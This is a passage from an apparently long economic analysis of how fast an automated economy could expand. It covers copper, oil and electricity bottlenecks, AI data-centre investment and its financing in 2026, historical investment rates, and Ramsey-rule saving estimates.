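Shortages of materials could also slow the conversion. Erdil and Besiroglu first use history to roughly estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the age of farming, and one major new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. If bottlenecks keep appearing at that rate, there is a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a lower probability after looking at land, energy and capital individually. One past bottleneck isn't much data, so the 40% is mainly a reason not to be surprised by a new obstacle.

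Copper is the metal most likely to cause problems. Binder assumes that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to the share of copper in the ore. If the share halves, a mine has to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Smelting costs hardly change, because mines send smelters a concentrate of standard quality.

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the capital stock would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes. Known resources of about 2.1 billion tonnes are large enough for this, but ore at the newest mines would contain 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%. If the economy grew to five times its current size, that ore would contain about 0.25% copper.

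The share of copper in the ore from Chile's mines fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%.

The speed of mining may be a bigger problem than the quality of the ore. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. To double the copper in use within five years, they would have to produce 160 million tonnes a year, seven times as much. The requirement should be lower in practice, because an automated economy would build factories and power lines but wouldn't need a second set of houses. Aluminium could also replace much of the copper. Even so, mining companies would have to open new mines much faster than they do now.

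Other metals raise narrower problems. Iron ore is so plentiful that mining a tonne would take at most 1.4 times as much capital as it does today, even in an economy ten times the size. Nickel is worse, and could need 2.5 times as much capital per tonne in an economy only five times today's size. Lithium reserves would last about 125 years at the current rate of mining.

Dysprosium, a rare earth metal, may matter more for robots. It makes up 2% to 4% of the strongest heat-resistant magnets, which manufacturers use in compact electric motors. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so getting enough dysprosium could mean mining 50 to 100 times its mass in metals that nobody needs. Robots could instead use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but these are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, so the motors would be bulkier.

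Binder finds that realistic cost increases for each metal lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02. But this result is little help in predicting the first few years, when the problem would be a shortage of working mines.

### Oil and gas

Oil differs from copper because people burn it. Builders can't reuse the diesel that went into an existing dam, so every new copy of the capital stock takes new fuel.

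Binder starts with the roughly 1,570 billion barrels of oil extracted so far. About a quarter of world output has gone into investment, and the industries that make capital goods use more energy per dollar than the average industry. From this he estimates that about a third of the oil, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital.

An economy four times as large would need three more copies of that capital. At 500 billion barrels of oil each, they would use 1,500 billion, which is about all the recoverable oil that remains. That leaves nothing for driving, flying or making plastics during the expansion. Even doubling the economy would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels including those uses, and more of it would have to come from expensive sources. Oil from the Middle East's onshore fields is profitable at about $27 a barrel, while oil sands need about $65 and Arctic oil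 about $90.

The estimate of 500 billion barrels is rough. One reader pointed out that smelters and power stations rely more on coal and gas than on oil, and that some of the capital built with past oil no longer exists. Both points suggest that the estimate is too high. A few companies also already turn coal or gas into liquid fuel commercially, though this would need a huge expansion.

Gas would last longer. People have used only about 16% of the recoverable supply, and Binder expects serious shortages only when the economy is eight to ten times today's size. Gas could fuel about three doublings of the economy, enough for most of the first decade in the model with a half-year lag and 50% investment. Burning it would also release a great deal of carbon dioxide, so governments concerned about the climate may not allow a conversion powered by gas, even if there is enough gas for it.

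### Replacing fossil fuels with electricity

Switching to solar or nuclear power would avoid the fuel shortage but require more electricity, and the electricity industry is already the slowest to grow. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. Even then, today's economy would need 42% more electricity than it now uses, and an economy twice as large would need 2.8 times what today's economy uses.

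Clean power also takes more capital than fossil fuels. Before lags are included, switching to it lowers Binder's maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar power and batteries. Fossil fuels would lose most of this advantage as they ran short, because the rate falls to 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital.

The formula for a small automated sector turns these rates into conversion times. The table uses a capital-output ratio of 3.

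| Energy source | Years to match today's capital, investing 13% of output | Investing 1% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 5.4 | 10.9 |

With large outside investment, clean power would add less than two years to the conversion. With small investment, it would add three or four years, and the conversion would take the whole decade. The solar and nuclear figures are both optimistic, because the solar figure allows for little storage and the nuclear figure leaves out construction lags. If all capital took as long to build as the Vogtle reactors, growth under the one-sector formula would fall from 0.50 to about 0.19. An economy that used nuclear power could grow faster than this because it would still build factories quickly, but only if builders learned to finish reactors in a few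 years.

Solar power could be built quickly because factories can mass-produce most of its capital, such as panels, batteries, steel and cables, and because part of a solar farm can supply electricity while crews install the rest. A conversion that relied more on solar power would depend more on making batteries and grid equipment quickly.

Electricity companies have only recently started to expand. According to The Information, demand in the United States hardly grew for about 20 years, so utilities had little reason to build. Investor-owned utilities now plan to spend $1.1 trillion over five years, twice their annual rate over the previous ten. That is $220 billion a year, less than 1% of American output, so the country could afford to spend far more. Permits and equipment may be harder to get than money. The pipeline company Williams has urged Congress to make permits easier to get, and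 it is building gas plants that supply data centres directly, including one for Meta in Ohio.

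## How much of their output societies would invest

American electricity companies are expanding largely to supply AI data centres. The money going into those data centres is the best evidence so far of how much investors will spend on AI before they know what it will earn.

### What AI companies invest now

This table shows what eight companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. The first four figures are company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The others come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

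| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | 93 |
| SpaceX | 86 |
| CoreWeave | 38 |
| Nebius | 27 |
| Total | about 970 |

The total is about 0.8% of world output, or 3% of American output. It is only a rough measure of AI investment because it includes Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, may count some leased equipment twice, and leaves out Chinese companies.

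The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. If spending by all eight doubled every year, it would reach about 12% of today's world output in 2030, so either spending growth has to slow within a few years or the economy has to grow much faster.

Forecasters expect growth in the largest companies' spending to slow. The research firm Capital Economics expects these companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, up from $800 billion in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Bank of America estimates as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. These figures imply growth of roughly 25% to 45%. Few companies have published plans for 2027, but Amazon has announced that it will spend well over $220 billion. SpaceX plans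 to spend $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

By comparison, computers and robots for the world's entire workforce would cost about 2% of output a year for ten years at the central estimates. Current spending is already more than a third of that, although today's AI systems can't do most of the work.

### A $10 trillion projection for the United States

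The most detailed projection is in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School. He estimates the cost of a typical AI data centre and applies it to the capacity that developers are building or planning.

A site that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the total, the building for $2.2 billion and new power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed today. At $41 billion per gigawatt, those 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. Developers would also have started on another 118 gigawatts for completion after 2032, which brings total spending from 2025 to 2032 to about $10.3 trillion.

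This AI investment averages 3.6% of American output a year. American railways took 2.2% a year between 1870 and 1890, and highways took 1.1% between 1956 and 1973, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). But the railway boom lasted 20 years, so it took the equivalent of about 44% of one year's output in total, while eight years of AI investment at 3.6% would take 29%.

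$10.3 trillion spread over eight years is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 1% of today's world output. So even an infrastructure boom larger than any in American history would take only about 4% of what the world invests each year.

The projection depends on developers finishing what they have planned. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate has also risen quickly. It was $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of output a year, in a draft from March 2026.

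CNA reports that the AI industry would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion, so their revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year. Capital Economics considers even $2 trillion by the early 2030s very unlikely.

Whether $3.7 trillion is realistic depends on how much work AI can do. That is roughly 6% of the world's wages, if wages are about half of world output. AI that could do most office work would probably earn that much, unless competition pushed its price down close to its cost. AI that only helped people work somewhat faster might not.

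Data centres also don't last as long as railways. A railway line can carry trains for many decades, but about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, replacing it across 183 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $1 trillion a year. Investors who built too early would lose most of the value of their capital within a few years, and companies in a later boom could reuse the buildings and power lines but few of the chips.

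### Borrowing and falling share prices

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for all of this from their own profits. In 2020, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent 38% of the cash from their operations on capital. The Irish Times reports that the share rose to 69% in 2025 and that company forecasts for 2026 imply 113%. The extra 13%, about $93 billion, has to come from lenders or shareholders.

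These five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, reports that large American technology companies sold just over $100 billion of bonds in all of 2025. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion the same way.

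Other investors increasingly own the data centres and lease them to technology companies. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project that Meta began on its own. It then sold 80% of the project to outside investors, who could borrow against the rent Meta had agreed to pay. He estimates that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment in such deals.

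Outside finance greatly raises the limit on AI investment. The five companies have operating cash flow of about $700 billion a year, while the world invests about $32 trillion. But lenders need more reassurance than a founder who is willing to risk the company's own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the lack of transparency in these deals to the mortgage lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis, although he doesn't think financial distress is imminent. The January BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) rated the risks to financial stability as moderate, but argued that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

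Some investors have become less willing to wait for returns. At the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day. Investors were worried about how much the growth cost, not about weak demand for computing. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had all spent more cash during the quarter than they took in.

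The fall in share prices hasn't yet reduced spending. The four companies' plans for 2026 are almost the same as they were in July, and Microsoft's $5 billion cut was due to late deliveries. The fall may reduce spending later, because lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares.

### Where the resources come from

A country can invest more in data centres by consuming less, by investing less in other things or by importing more than it exports. The United States is doing the last two to some extent. AI equipment and software added more than a percentage point to its annualised growth in early 2026, but higher net imports of the same goods offset about half a point of that. The world as a whole can't import anything, so a worldwide expansion would require lower consumption, less investment in other things or growth in output.

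Construction shows how one kind of investment may displace another. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) reports that between 2024 and August 2026, the value of new data centre construction in the United States rose by $48 billion, to $85 billion a year, while construction of new homes fell by $29 billion. High interest rates would have hurt housebuilding anyway, so these figures don't prove that data centres caused the fall. But the IMF (2026) describes a similar split across the American economy, with AI-intensive industries pulling ahead of construction, manufacturing and other industries that are sensitive to interest rates. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) warned that manufacturers would find it harder to raise capital, and that small businesses were already cutting their investment plans.

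The effect on a technology explosion depends on which investment is cut. Building fewer homes would free builders and materials for laboratories and power stations, but building fewer machine-tool factories would slow every later stage, because an automated economy would need far more machinery than today's economy makes.

### China and the Second World War

The highest investment rates on record show how much of their output societies have been willing to invest. China has invested about 40% or more of its output for roughly two decades, peaking at around 47% in the early 2010s. Its households consume less than 40% of output, compared with about two thirds in the United States.

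Chinese households gave up a share of output, but their consumption still rose quickly because the economy was growing so fast. Later, the returns on investment fell, and some of the money went into apartments that nobody lives in.

China's rate is close to what a compressed century might require. Physical inputs for the coming century's research would take about 18% of today's output each year for ten years, and an automated workforce would take about 2%. Adding both to the 25% that the world now invests gives about 45%. This is an average, and investment would rise steeply towards the end of the decade, which would be affordable only if output had grown by then. China's rate also lies between the 30% and 50% limits on investment in Binder's conversion model. Switching between those limits changes the time to the first doubling by only about a year.

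Countries have diverted even more of their output in wartime. At the height of the Second World War, military spending was roughly 40% of output in the United States and more than half in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. Civilian consumption per person fell by about 15% in Britain and by far more in the Soviet Union, where many people went hungry. According to official statistics, American consumption hardly fell, because the war put idle workers and factories back to work, though the government rationed many goods and stopped production of civilian cars in 1942.

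Most of this spending wasn't investment. Tanks don't produce anything, so wartime economies didn't get the compounding growth that an automated economy would. The war does show that governments can take a very large share of output away from consumers within two or three years when people believe their country's survival depends on it. The war is weaker evidence about what people would accept in peacetime.

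### How much people would choose to save

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a country should save if it cares about both present and future consumption. His result leads to a simple rule, now called the Ramsey rule:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − discount rate) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption

In symbols, g = (r − ρ) ÷ η.

- r is the yearly return on an extra dollar of capital.
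- ρ is the discount rate, which is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait for it.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. At 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar saved. Saving earns a return of r, but people discount the payoff at a rate of ρ because it comes later, and by a further η × g because those who receive it will be richer. People should save more until the return equals the total discount rate, so that r = ρ + η × g. Rearranging this equation gives the rule.

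Suppose η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 2%. With a 5% return on capital, consumption should grow by (5% − 2%) ÷ 1.5, or 2% a year, which is close to what rich countries have experienced. In a fully automated economy, the return on capital is roughly the maximum growth rate, because a dollar of machines can make more machines at that rate. Binder's estimate of this rate, with construction lags and plants running day and night, is 0.59 a year. Consumption should then grow at (0.59 − 0.02) ÷ 1.5, or 0.38 a year, and double in less than two years.

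In such an economy, the share of output that people reinvest, after replacing worn-out capital, is the growth rate divided by the return. Here it is 0.38 ÷ 0.59, or 64%. The next table shows how growth and this share depend on people's preferences.

| Aversion to uneven consumption (η) | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 (97% reinvested) | 0.49 (83%) |
| 1.5 | 0.38 (64%) | 0.33 (55%) |
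| 2 | 0.29 (48%) | 0.25 (42%) |
| 4 | 0.14 (24%) | 0.12 (21%) |

Binder cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The last row is therefore outside the usual range, but even there the economy grows about four times as fast as today's.

His own example gives growth of 0.32 a year (a doubling time of 2.2 years) with day-and-night operation and 0.57 (1.2 years) if plants run every hour of the week. The rule gives nearly the same figures if η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 10%. That discount rate is high, but Binder points out that political instability or the risk of a catastrophe could make people much less willing to wait for rewards.

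The main reason to expect high saving in an automated economy is that the sacrifice would be short. If people halved their consumption and it then grew at 0.38 a year, it would return to its old level in 1.8 years. In today's economy, at 2% growth, this would take about 35 years. The 1.8-year figure assumes that the economy has already converted to fast growth. During the first years of conversion, people would wait longer for their consumption to recover.

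The Ramsey rule also leaves out inequality, since it treats society as a single household that owns all the capital and shares the gains. If AI moved income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to wealthy shareholders, who save much of it, the investment rate could rise without anyone deciding that it should. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises part of this possibility, suggesting that displaced workers may cut their consumption by more than other workers increase theirs. The same shift could make high investment politically unpopular, since the people consuming less wouldn't be the ones who got rich two years later.

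### Competition between states

Binder expects competition to push investment above the level a single planner would choose. Companies compete for customers and countries for power, so those that consume more of their output soon fall behind.

In his example, two countries start at the same size and can each grow at up to 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so they grow at 0.8 and 0.4. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If the example continued for five years, the first would produce more than seven times as much. A government that feared its rival would find that gap hard to accept and might impose wartime levels of saving in peacetime.

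This argument works only if production translates into power quickly enough to matter. A country with nuclear weapons might feel safe with a smaller economy. Rivals could also agree to limits if each could check that the other was complying. Governments in an arms race would want weapons as well as factories. If a government spent half of the extra output on weapons, competition would raise growth by much less than it reduced consumption.

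### Why actual investment is far lower

Binder's example starts with full automation, so it doesn't cover how much to invest before AI can do all work. *GATE* (2025), a model developed at Epoch AI, covers this earlier period. It has three linked parts. Investment buys effective computing power, which grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. That computing power automates more tasks. Automation then raises output, which people either consume or invest, and some of the new investment goes back into AI. Users can change the assumptions and run their own simulations. Its developers call it an early attempt, similar in design to the models economists use for climate policy.

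The feedback in this kind of model can justify spending far more on AI than companies spend now. By a rough calculation (not GATE's own), if full automation doubled world output, getting it a year earlier would be worth about $128 trillion, before subtracting the cost of the machines. A 1% chance of getting it a year earlier would therefore be worth about $1.3 trillion, which is more than the eight companies in the first table plan to invest in all of 2026.

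Companies have good reasons not to act on this argument. Most of the $128 trillion would go to customers, workers or competitors, so a company couldn't use it to repay its lenders. Extra money may not speed up automation either. If chip plants are already running at full capacity, more spending mostly raises the price of chips.

The returns are also very uncertain. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Storm (2025) argues that adding more data, chips and money can't produce the general intelligence that would justify the investment, and that the data centre bubble will burst. Cloud revenues have grown strongly since then, which counts against the simplest version of this view. But selling a lot of computing to AI developers doesn't prove that they will make a profit.

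Interest rates give some idea of what lenders expect. If people expected consumption to grow by 20% a year, they would have little reason to save unless they earned a very high return. With η at 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 32% after inflation. The actual rate is slightly below 2.5%, based on figures in The Irish Times. Bond markets could be wrong or slow to react to something unprecedented, but most lenders clearly don't expect an industrial explosion soon.

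Interest rates would probably rise a long way if societies invested a much larger share of their output. Someone building automated factories with a 50% return could easily pay 15%, while housebuilders and ordinary manufacturers could not, so high rates would move resources into the automated sector. They would also cause a lot of damage. Public debt worldwide is nearly equal to a year's output, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost governments nearly 1% of output a year, and many households couldn't afford to renew their mortgages. Governments could use the tax revenue from faster growth to help, but interest payments might rise before that revenue arrived.

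Higher interest rates are a more serious obstacle before the returns are certain, because AI companies must then pay more to borrow without yet having the profits of full automation. In the summer of 2026, the price of insuring against a default by CoreWeave implied about a 50% chance that it would default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. A wave of defaults could stop new projects for years even if the technology kept improving.

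Public opposition is growing too. Many American states have offered tax breaks to attract data centres, but officials are now reconsidering them because of lost revenue and higher electricity bills. Nevada has reduced its tax breaks and will ask data centres to pay for the energy and water they need, IPM reports. After the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, economists and investors expect data centres to become slower and more expensive to build, according to CBS News. Some politicians want a moratorium on construction and others want milder rules, so projects that already have permits will probably go ahead.

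So far, voters have reacted to investment of about 3% of American output. An industrial explosion would need ten times that share or more, and would bring mines, factories and power lines to many places that have never had a data centre. If it made people richer within a few years, as the Ramsey example suggests, opposition might fade. But governments would have to approve much of the construction before most voters had seen any benefit.
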